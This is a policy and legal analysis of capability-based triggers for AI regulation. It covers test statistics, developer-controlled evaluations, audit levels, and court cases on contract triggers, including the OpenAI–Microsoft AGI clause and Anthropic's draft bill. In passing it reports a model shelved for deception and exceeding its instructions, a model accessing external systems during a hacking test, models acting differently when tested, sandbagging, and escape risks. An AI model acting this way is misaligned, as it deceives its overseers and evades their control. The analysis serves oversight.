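Each rule misclassifies some models. On a 100-task test, a model whose true rate is 46% would score above 50 about 18% of the time, and the point-estimate rule would wrongly cover it. Under the lower-end rule, a model whose true rate is 60% would go uncovered 46% of the time. The lower-end rule also gives developers a reason to use small tests, because on a 20-task test a model has to solve 15 tasks, or 75%, before the rule applies. Under the upper-end rule, by contrast, a developer with a weak model has a reason to pay for a larger test to show that the model is below the threshold.

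These calculations treat the tasks as independent. If the 100 tasks are 20 groups of five near-copies, the model will tend to solve or fail each group as a whole. If it always does, the interval is as wide as for 20 tasks, about 35% to 75%. A clause that specifies only the number of tasks would not account for this.

The right rule depends on what happens when the trigger applies. The lower-end rule suits a prison sentence or a ban, since the state should have to prove its case. The upper-end rule suits a duty to report results or run more tests, because a false alarm does little harm. Raman and colleagues want thresholds with "adequate margins of safety" and would err on the side of caution. One simple way to do that is to keep using the point estimate but lower the threshold, for example from 50% to 40%, so that a court doesn't have to settle an argument about statistics.

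A ten-hour time-horizon threshold would have covered Opus 4.6 if the rule used the point estimate, 12 hours, but not if it used the lower end of the interval, 5.3 hours. If later intervals were proportionally as wide, the lower-end rule would not cover a model until its point estimate reached about 23 hours. At the current rate of doubling, a model would reach that level roughly four months after the first point estimate above ten hours.

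### Applying a rule to "greatly accelerate"

A drafter would still have to settle a lot about the first precursor trait in the Sanders and Casar bill. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure something close to it by estimating how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI.

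This does not quite mean that AI doubled the speed of research. If the rate rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for between half and all of the increase, AI alone raised it to between 1.5 and 2. The estimate also concerns progress on well-specified tasks. METR acknowledges that much of the confidential evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations.

The bill doesn't specify whether a 50% increase is "great" or which period to measure the increase from. The period matters because a model that doubles the pace of 2024 may add little to the pace of 2026. Replacing "greatly accelerate" with "at least double" would give the clause a threshold, but METR's central estimate would equal that threshold. Anthropic's models would be legal under the lower-end rule and banned under the upper-end rule.

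## Checking test results that the developer controls

METR could estimate how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research only because Anthropic let it see confidential evidence. Outsiders depend on the developer for most evidence about capabilities, especially before a model goes on sale. Under a capability trigger, that same developer takes on new duties if its model scores high.

### Five choices the developer makes

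A developer chooses whether to test a model, which version to test, when to test it, which tools and how much effort to use, and which results to publish. Each choice can change the outcome without anyone falsifying a score.

In April 2025 Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model ranked second on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version it released to the public ranked 32nd. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers keep many versions at once, including internal research models and versions adapted for particular customers. An accurate result for one version may therefore reveal little about the riskiest one. Outside testers can't always tell which version they are testing, because providers sometimes switch to a weaker one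 without notice when their servers are busy.

Testers need enough time because some abilities take months to find. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check its o3 model before release. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months of testing. Brundage and colleagues found that outside evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days.

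METR also tested o3 before its release, but reported having relatively little time and using only simple scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). It expected that more effort would raise the scores. Outside evaluators often face tight limits on how many queries they can send, and in January 2026 they rarely saw a model's written reasoning. Companies also often refuse to promise not to train on the test questions, and such training would make those questions unreliable for testing later models.

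Developers have just as much discretion over publication. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of the model and its test results, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a model card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Confidential contracts usually govern what outside testers may publish. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them, so readers can't ask them what they found.

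Outsiders find it hard to document that a developer ran no test, because they can't distinguish this from a developer not publishing its results. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but it didn't publish a model card until August. Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese model that an outsider had tested before release.

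Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes a negative result weaker evidence.

### The incentive not to look

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a trigger based on dangerous capabilities would give developers "perverse incentives" to avoid investigating and disclosing them. Only a developer that finds such a capability takes on new duties. The public relies on developers for much of what it knows about frontier risks, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to continue even with strong regulation and many more auditors. They see gathering that knowledge as a main purpose of regulation, so a rule that discourages developers from looking would work against that purpose. Dangerous capabilities are also likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to measure, so a developer that didn't look would have a plausible excuse.

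An example shows when the incentive is strong enough to matter. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 30% chance of finding a dangerous capability, which would trigger duties costing $50 million. If the capability exists and nobody finds it, there is a 2% chance of an accident that costs the developer $1 billion. Assume the duties would prevent the accident.

- expected cost of testing = $1 million + (30% × $50 million) = $16 million
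- expected cost of not testing = 30% × 2% × $1 billion = $6 million

Testing costs the developer $16 million, which is $10 million more than not testing. If testing also wins it a contract worth $15 million in profit, the net cost falls to $1 million and testing becomes the cheaper choice. A legislature can get the same result by presuming that the capability exists until a test shows otherwise. Not testing then costs the developer the full $50 million, compared with $16 million for testing.

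Customers give developers reasons to test. Brundage and colleagues expect independent audits to help a company win business from governments and regulated industries. But some developers have few such customers, and a less careful company can make similar safety claims at lower cost if nobody checks them. The commercial incentive to test is also stronger for some capabilities than others. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI advertised its Astra model as "state-of-the-art" in cybersecurity, among other fields. To make that claim, a company has to measure an ability that also helps attackers. Developers don't advertise a chatbot's skill with pathogens that could be used as weapons, so they would have less commercial reason to measure it.

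Liability can both encourage and discourage testing. A developer that never tested may have to explain to a court why a careful company would have skipped testing too, while a good audit could help a developer show that it took reasonable care. But a bad result in a developer's files is evidence that it knew of the danger. Fear of lawsuits therefore encourages testing mainly among developers that expect to pass or intend to fix whatever they find. Insurers could strengthen the incentive to test by offering better terms for audited models, but some are moving to exclude AI-related harm from their policies.

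Making testing compulsory is the most direct answer to Ball and Ramakrishnan. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to obtain independent outside evaluations, at least where they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and at the start of 2026 Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed. Developers that are required to test can also choose an easy test unless the rule sets a minimum level of effort.

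Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument is strong against a clause that imposes duties only after a test finds something but doesn't require anyone to run the test. It is weaker when coverage depends on something else, such as SB 53's compute threshold or the research-spending trigger they propose. Even then the incentive remains, because a bad result can still commit the developer to costly safeguards under its own framework.

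### Who decides under a company's own framework

A company makes the decisions under its own safety framework, and OpenAI has two such frameworks. In May 2026, it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* for complying with SB 53 and the EU code, but kept its older Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds. Anyone enforcing SB 53 would first have to establish which document contained the broken promise.

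Companies have sometimes acted as though a model had passed a threshold because they couldn't show that it hadn't. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with the stricter protections that its policy requires for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. It could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had this ability, though it had not concluded that it did. In December 2025 OpenAI began planning as though each new model might pose a "high" risk, as Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk*. This cautious approach avoids an argument about scores, but each company chose to apply it and could have decided that the same uncertain evidence was reassuring.

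When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, one of its thresholds was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer rule this out. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of its own staff. None of the 16 people surveyed thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools.

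Those 16 people probably knew more about the question than any outsider did, but they also worked for the company whose release depended on the answer. Brundage and colleagues describe how American regulators let Boeing employees certify parts of the 737 MAX on the government's behalf. In an internal survey, 39% of these employees reported "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. A court would want to know who chose the 16 respondents and whether they could answer anonymously, although the Boeing case isn't evidence of similar pressure at Anthropic.

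A company can also change the threshold. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under the framework, and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules again in August 2026, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during an internal hacking test. OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results.

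About two weeks later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it said was its first model to cross the "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). It limited the model at first to businesses so that they could fix vulnerabilities. Developers therefore do sometimes report crossing a serious threshold. But OpenAI had written this threshold and chosen the consequence, which still allowed it to sell the model. A company might be slower to report a result that triggered a legal ban.

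Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes the company has reached artificial general intelligence but leaves users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. If a clause were triggered by "artificial general intelligence" but didn't name who decides whether it has been reached, there would be no finding to rely on.

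### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception. Ray adds that the model would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking for further instructions. OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

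OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra was probably expensive. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. The cancellation is the best recent evidence that developers don't always avoid or ignore bad news about their own models.

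OpenAI's decision is weaker evidence that a capability trigger would work, because OpenAI objected to how the model tended to behave rather than what it could do. A model can be highly capable and well behaved, or fail OpenAI's tests while remaining below every capability threshold. OpenAI's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" also leaves out the measure and the threshold, so an outsider couldn't use it to check the decision or apply the same standard to another company.

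A developer can still use a model internally after deciding not to release it. Jain said that OpenAI wanted its development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it to users". A trigger that applied only on release would not cover such a model.

### What an outside audit could establish

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rate how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer can support. The levels depend largely on the auditor's access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model questions and read its answers. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning, and white-box access covers the whole model, including its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour).

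| Level | Main access | Feasibility, as estimated in January 2026 | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system through its public interface, with safety filters on or off; some written reasoning and internal documents | Feasible now | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Gray-box access to key systems with all safeguards removable; samples of logs and training data; staff interviews | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
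| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; full records of computing use; authority to examine anything | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment | Several million dollars a year |

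An AAL-1 audit usually takes a few weeks, and the auditor accepts most of the company's statements. If the auditor gets the model to write working attack code, that is good evidence of the capability, but an auditor's failure to do so in such a short time proves little. An AAL-1 audit can therefore help a regulator prove that a model has passed a capability threshold, but it does little to support a developer's claim that its model is below one. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. METR read an unredacted version of the report and could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

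An AAL-2 audit takes months. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, looks for signs that a model is underperforming on purpose, and checks that the tested model is the one customers use. The audit can find careless work or cherry-picked results. It would be enough to support a finding that the company's published score is accurate and that the company followed its own release procedure, but the auditor still assumes that the company isn't hiding another model.

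AAL-3 addresses that assumption. Auditors work with the company for years and compare its records of computing use with the training runs it has declared, so they could support a claim that it had no undisclosed run above an agreed size. The company could still deceive them with a sophisticated fraud if it tampered with the monitoring equipment. AAL-4 is for cases where one party expects another to cheat, including treaties between rival states. Even AAL-4 can't rule out a completely new method of evasion.

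A drafter who requires "an independent audit", as Illinois's legislators did, should therefore specify the level, because AAL-1 and AAL-3 audits would support very different conclusions. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Cost is a minor obstacle for those companies, since a $1 million audit is 0.2% of revenue for a developer at SB 53's $500 million threshold. A startup could find even AAL-1 hard to afford.

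The shortage of auditors is more serious. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety testing of frontier models, in a handful of nonprofits and government institutes. Audits also go out of date quickly, because a developer can change a model's tools, filters or instructions the day after one is finished. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors specify the version and settings each conclusion covers, and that the conclusion expire after a material change. Auditors have not yet agreed on how large a change must be to count as material.

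### Compared with a financial audit

A trigger based on audited revenue can draw on a long-established profession and body of law, while a capability trigger mostly can't.

| | Audit of a listed American company's accounts | Outside test of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The auditor can withhold a clean opinion if the company refuses to provide records | The developer usually sets the terms in a confidential contract |
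| Standards | Detailed accounting and auditing rules; a public oversight board inspects auditors | Some voluntary standards; no agreed test for a dangerous capability |
| Liability | Investors can sue the auditor, and regulators can fine or bar it | Largely unsettled |
| Who pays | The audited company | The developer, charities or governments |

Access makes the biggest practical difference. A financial auditor who can't see important records has to qualify their opinion or decline to give one, and investors notice. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw the same kind of adverse conclusion when a developer refuses access without a good reason. Currently, an evaluator that complains may lose access to the developer's next model.

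Standards for AI evaluation have begun to appear. Several evaluation organisations formed the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, and its first standard covers evaluators' independence, access and freedom to choose their methods, among other things. OpenAI has promised to work with other developers on industry-led standards and to advocate ways of measuring capabilities that are compatible across countries. American accounting standards also come from a private board, but the SEC oversees it. Standards that developers wrote for themselves would need similar supervision before a court could give them much weight.

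Liability gives financial auditors a reason to be careful, but it might drive AI auditors away. An evaluator with 30 employees can't bear the risk of a lawsuit from a developer whose share price fell after a critical report. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow recognised practices. They warn that poorly drafted protection could leave neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm.

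Companies normally pay for their own financial audits, which has contributed to some of the auditing profession's worst failures. In one year, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen had strong reasons to keep Enron happy, and it audited some arrangements that it had helped design. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress restricted such consulting and created the board that now inspects auditors. The board still finds auditors who follow procedures without noticing larger problems.

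Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion on its balance sheet probably didn't exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for years, reportedly relying on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking the bank directly. An AAL-1 auditor takes a similar risk by accepting the developer's account of which models it has and how it trained them.

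Auditors' independence will be harder to secure in AI than in finance because there are so few clients. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of their fees. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers. An audit firm that earned equal fees from eight of them, and had no other clients, would receive 12.5% of its fees from each.

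Insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy could pay auditors instead, and AAL-3 already requires payment from someone other than the audited company. Some evidence suggests that this helps. In a randomised trial of pollution audits in Gujarat, India, published in 2013, researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were much less likely to pass a factory that was breaking pollution limits than auditors whom the factories chose and paid, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid.

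## How courts and contracts settle disputes over triggers

An auditor or evaluator can report a finding but can't force a developer to accept it. If the two sides disagree about whether a trigger applies, a court may have to decide. The judge needs a condition clear enough to apply, admissible evidence and a rule about which side has the burden of proof. It also helps if the clause says who decides whether the trigger applies and the court can review their finding.

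Judges often interpret vague words, so an imprecise condition may still be enforceable. But they generally go by what the words mean rather than what the drafters hoped to achieve, and the result can surprise both sides. In extreme cases, a court will refuse to enforce a contract term because it is too uncertain. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. The Sanders and Casar bill runs this risk because it imposes prison sentences and relies on unmeasured traits.

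In American federal courts, a party that calls an expert has to show that the testimony is more likely than not based on sufficient facts and reliable methods. Judges often ask what the method's error rate is and whether specialists accept it. An accountant applying generally accepted accounting principles can answer easily, but an evaluator who spent two weeks trying to get a model to design a pathogen has no accepted method to cite and no known error rate.

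The burden of proof usually falls on the party that sues, which in a civil case has to show that its version is more likely than not to be true. Suppose California sues a private developer under SB 53 and can only estimate, from cloud companies' invoices, that the developer's revenue was between $460 million and $530 million. The state would probably lose on that evidence, but it could ask the court to order the developer to produce its books. A rebuttable presumption would go further by shifting the burden to the developer.

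If a contract names an expert to settle a dispute, courts generally hold both sides to the expert's answer, unless there was fraud or the expert answered a different question from the one in the contract. If the contract names nobody, each side calls its own experts and the judge chooses between them.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

The best-known AI trigger in a contract would have ended some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). The companies have announced some of the terms but have not published the full contract. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the clause changed, using OpenAI's public statements and one press report.

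| Date | Condition | Decider | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft to commercialise OpenAI's "pre-AGI" technologies | Not announced | OpenAI's announcement |
| 2023 | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors | Reportedly OpenAI alone | Press reports of an undisclosed agreement |
| October 2025 | AGI, with no published contractual definition | OpenAI declares it and an expert panel verifies it | OpenAI's announcement |
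| April 2026 | None for the revenue payments, which have an end date and a cap | None needed | OpenAI's announcement |

OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether its 2019 contract with Microsoft used the same words is not public. If it did, a judge hearing a dispute would have had to decide how to measure "most". If a model outperformed people at work that earned 60% of wages but made up 40% of jobs, each company could have claimed the definition supported it.

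Nolan (2025) writes in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft was reportedly worried it would do so prematurely. Courts can place some limits on that discretion. Under Delaware law, for example, a judge may require a party to use it reasonably and in good faith. But Microsoft would have had to prove that OpenAI had not done so, which is difficult when the definition of AGI is broad enough for honest people to disagree about whether it has been met.

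The $100 billion figure comes from a December 2024 report by The Information on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. As Willison quotes the report, OpenAI's systems needed "the ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* gives a different account of the report, in which the systems must outperform people at most commercially valuable work and also generate the returns.

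The difference between having earned $100 billion and being able to earn it would have mattered in court. Accounts can show whether a company has earned that much, although the parties may dispute how to calculate profit. Deciding whether its systems are able to earn that much requires a forecast. Over ten years, the total would exceed $100 billion if OpenAI's expert predicted $11 billion a year, but fall short if Microsoft's expert predicted $9 billion.

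In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft added a requirement that an independent panel verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified one, and Microsoft would keep its rights to confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032, even if OpenAI reached AGI earlier.

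A panel would have made the clause easier to enforce, because a court could have relied on its finding instead of deciding what counts as general intelligence. But the announcement did not cover who would choose the panel, what evidence it would see, how long it would have or whether Microsoft could start the process. In a joint statement in February 2026, the companies said only that the definition and the process were unchanged.

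Two months later, the companies removed the AGI condition from the revenue payments. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers that the AGI clause is no longer in force. That seems right for the payments, although the announcement does not mention deleting the definition. A court can enforce the new terms by checking the date and OpenAI's revenue records.

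No court ever ruled on the clause, so nobody knows whether any version was enforceable. The companies' decision to replace it with dates suggests that the condition caused them problems, but this is weak evidence because they renegotiated other valuable terms at the same time, including the exclusivity of Microsoft's licence. The change came just in time to avoid a dispute, because OpenAI's president now believes the company has reached AGI. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI could have ended the revenue payments if the panel agreed.

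### Argentina's growth-linked securities

After defaulting on its debt, Argentina gave creditors securities that would pay out if its economy did well. The Court of Appeal's *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor* (2024) sets out the terms. A chart gave a "base case" for real GDP (national output measured in the prices of a fixed base year) for each year from 2005 to 2034. Argentina owed a payment if actual real GDP was above the base case and had also grown faster than it, until total payments reached a cap. Argentina's own statistics agency, INDEC, calculated the GDP figures that determined whether Argentina had to pay.

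The chart used 1993 prices. Statistics agencies are supposed to move to a newer base year every five to ten years and update what they count at the same time, so the contract included an adjustment. It multiplied the base case for each year by a fraction:

adjusted base case = B × (N ÷ O)

where B is the figure in the chart, N is that year's actual output in the new prices and O is the same year's output in 1993 prices.

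In March 2014 Argentina's statistics agency, INDEC, switched to 2004 prices and reported growth for 2013, which later data put at 2.93%. To convert the base case to the new prices, Argentina calculated a single fraction from 2012 figures and applied it to every year in the chart. This left the base case's growth rates unchanged, including 3.22% for 2013. Reported growth was lower, so Argentina announced that it owed nothing.

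The investors argued that the contract required a new fraction every year, which would make the new prices cancel out. Output is above the adjusted base case when N > B × (N ÷ O), which is the same as O > B, and the growth test simplifies in the same way. The securities would therefore pay only when they would have paid under the 1993 method. Guillermo Nielsen, who had led the debt restructuring as Argentina's finance secretary, put the adjusted growth rate for 2013 at about 1.38%, well below actual growth of 2.93%.

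The investors also alleged that Argentina had changed the base year to avoid paying, according to Brattle, a consulting firm that worked for them. The change could have had an innocent reason, since the International Monetary Fund had been pressing Argentina to update its figures because it thought the old method overstated GDP. The trial judge never decided whether Argentina had acted in bad faith, because the investors won on the wording.

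The High Court awarded €1.33 billion in April 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Argentina's appeal in June 2024, as 39 Essex Chambers' *Court of Appeal rules on construction of securities* (2024) reports. The appeal judges found the wording clear. The adjustment applied if the base year was "at any time" a year other than 1993, which covers every year after the switch, not just the moment of switching. The fraction also expressly required output in 1993 prices.

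Argentina objected that INDEC had stopped producing those figures and that no statistics agency kept an obsolete series going for this purpose. Both sides accepted that Argentina had an implied duty to publish whatever data the contract needed. The judges held that this duty covered the old series, which would not be unduly difficult or expensive to maintain, so Argentina could not escape the condition by ceasing to publish it.

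Argentina's other main argument was that the investors' reading could make it pay during a recession. Its expert gave an example in which output fell by 10% under the new method but grew by 3.3% under the old one. The judges gave the example little weight because the largest gap between two methods in any year since 1950 was about 3.5 percentage points.

Manipulation is hard to prove when there are also legitimate reasons to change the method. The investors didn't have to prove manipulation because the courts read the contract as tying the result to the original method.

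### The Auris surgical robots

Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, in 2019. It paid $3.4 billion upfront and promised up to $2.35 billion more if the robots reached milestones, mostly clearances from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Lawyers call this kind of conditional payment an earnout. Earnouts create a conflict of interest because, after the sale, the buyer controls the work that would make it owe more.

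The contract required J&J to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to reach the regulatory milestones, judged by J&J's usual practice for "priority medical device products" with similar commercial potential at a similar stage.

The contract referred to 510(k) clearance, which is for devices substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA then decided that the first general surgery use of Auris's main robot, iPlatform, would instead need "de novo" review, a more demanding route for new kinds of device. J&J reached none of the milestones (Arnold & Porter, *Efforts and Earnouts*, 2026).

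Auris's former shareholders sued through a representative, Fortis Advisors, alleging that J&J had neglected the milestones for its own business reasons. The trial court found that J&J had made iPlatform compete with a robot from its own Verb project and had then combined the two programmes. It awarded the shareholders more than $1 billion in 2024.

The Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of the lower court's decision in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026). It held that the "priority" wording prevented J&J from putting the milestones aside whenever profit or competition with its other products made that attractive. It also upheld a finding that J&J had used fraud to get Auris to accept one of the conditional payments. J&J's chief executive had made a false statement, either knowingly or without caring whether it was true. A clause limiting the sellers' remedies could not by itself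 defeat the fraud claim.

The Delaware Supreme Court ruled for J&J on the first iPlatform milestone. The trial judge had held that the implied duty of good faith required J&J to seek de novo review once the 510(k) route closed. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling because the contract expressly required 510(k) clearance and the parties could have foreseen a change in FDA policy. Judges will not use the implied duty to add protections that "easily could have been drafted". The milestone accounted for $300 million of the original award, according to Weinstein, Richter and colleagues in *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud*.

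The final judgment on 26 January 2026 was for about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the sellers' law firm.

### What the judges did not have to measure

The two cases show that courts will enforce both financial and technical conditions, but neither court had to measure the disputed quantity. In London, the economists largely agreed on what each reading of the contract would produce. In Delaware, the FDA decided whether a robot was good enough, and everybody accepted that J&J had not obtained the clearances.

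The Auris case is good evidence that a court can enforce a technical condition when an independent body gives a yes-or-no answer. It is much weaker evidence that a judge could decide whether a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, because no agency issues a clearance that settles that question.

The duty of effort would be easier to adapt for AI. The court could compare J&J's treatment of Auris with its treatment of its other priority products. A similar clause could require a developer to test for dangerous capabilities with as much skill and computing power as it uses to improve the abilities it advertises. If the developer spent 40 staff-weeks getting the best coding score from a model and three days testing it on biology, a judge could find a breach from the developer's own records without deciding what the model can do.

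Those records are useful only if the other side can get them. Parties to an American lawsuit can usually demand relevant internal documents before trial, as the sellers in the J&J case could. But a regulator or contracting partner with no right to inspect anything before suing may never learn enough to bring a case.

Auris's sellers lost $300 million, which shows the risk of naming a single test in a contract. The law firm Fried Frank advises drafters to plan for a regulator eliminating or replacing the approval they specify (*Earnout Lessons from Del. Supreme Court Decision in J&J v. Fortis Advisors*, 2026). AI benchmarks become outdated even faster than regulatory approvals, so a clause that names one should also name a successor or someone with the authority to choose it.

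Both cases took years. Argentina refused to pay in December 2014 and lost its appeal nearly ten years later. Auris's sellers waited almost seven years from the sale for a final judgment. Interest can compensate investors for a delay, but a court meant to prevent an attack has to act before the attack happens.

### The court test in Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes when the government could block a model's release or use under the bill. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and meet SB 53's threshold of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's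 control.

Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, DC (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026). The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators (Hashim, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026). The department would need to make its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had said.

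California's SB 53 doesn't require the risk to be imminent. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) follows the law's definition in requiring a "foreseeable and material" risk, which can be years away.

To block a model because of its skill with pathogens, the department would probably have to prove that:

- the model has the dangerous ability
- people can use it despite the developer's safeguards
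- somebody with the means and the intention is likely to do so
- the harm would exceed one of the thresholds
- the danger is imminent

A capability test is direct evidence only of what the model can do. Repeating the test with the safeguards switched on helps show whether they block that ability. No test of the model shows how many people are planning an attack or when they will act, so the department would also need intelligence reports or other evidence.

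A serious danger might fail this test. Suppose one group a year gets past a model's safeguards and tries to make a pathogen, and the model raises the group's chance of success from 1% to 5%. The model then adds a 4% chance of an attack each year, or about 0.3% each month. If a successful attack killed 10,000 people on average, the model would cause 400 expected deaths a year. Many people would want to block the model, but a judge who understood "imminent" to mean that an attack was probably about to happen would have to refuse.

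The judge could also read "imminent" to mean that the danger already exists, even if the attack may never come. American workplace safety law takes a middle position, treating a danger as imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious harm immediately, or before ordinary enforcement could remove it. Drafters could adapt that definition so that the government wouldn't need to predict the date of an attack.

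The difficulty of proving a danger in court would also depend on its cause. For a cyberattack, government experts could run the model against a copy of a real system and show the judge that it broke in. If a model had escaped its developer's control before, the department could present the logs. Nobody can safely or lawfully complete the equivalent test for a biological weapon, so evaluators use substitute tasks, and the developer's experts can argue that success at those tasks doesn't show the model could help someone make a real weapon.

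Timing is another problem. Before release, the developer can argue that no attack is imminent because outsiders can't yet use the model, but after release, the attack may come before the hearing. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours, but the developer chooses them and they can certify their own qualifications. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete by offering cheap, undemanding audits. An evaluator who sees little is likely to issue a clean report, which would help the developer in court.

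The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A judge is unlikely to ignore that harm, since the government's whole case would be about it. But Anthropic, which took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, could show from its accounts how much of that depended on one model, while the government would have a disputed estimate of a small probability of harm.

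Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the high standard in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, and compared the procedure with emergency action on workplace and chemical hazards. He accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". Anthropic has promised to rewrite the draft's section on overriding state laws, but Cimino offered only further discussion on blocking models.

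Mowshowitz replies that the workplace law Cimino cites lets the government get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He wants AI handled the same way, with the model taken down before the case is argued in court. Cimino's concern about abuse is reasonable, since a mistaken order could cost a developer billions of dollars. A short order that expires unless a judge confirms it would limit that damage, and Anthropic's own June framework lists this as an option.

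The framework would also let an agency seek to stop a developer from releasing further models if the developer had not completed the required evaluation, or had given the evaluator too little time or access. This condition would be much easier to prove, because a judge could decide whether it was met from contracts, emails and access logs, without ruling on what the model can do.

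## What regulators can enforce

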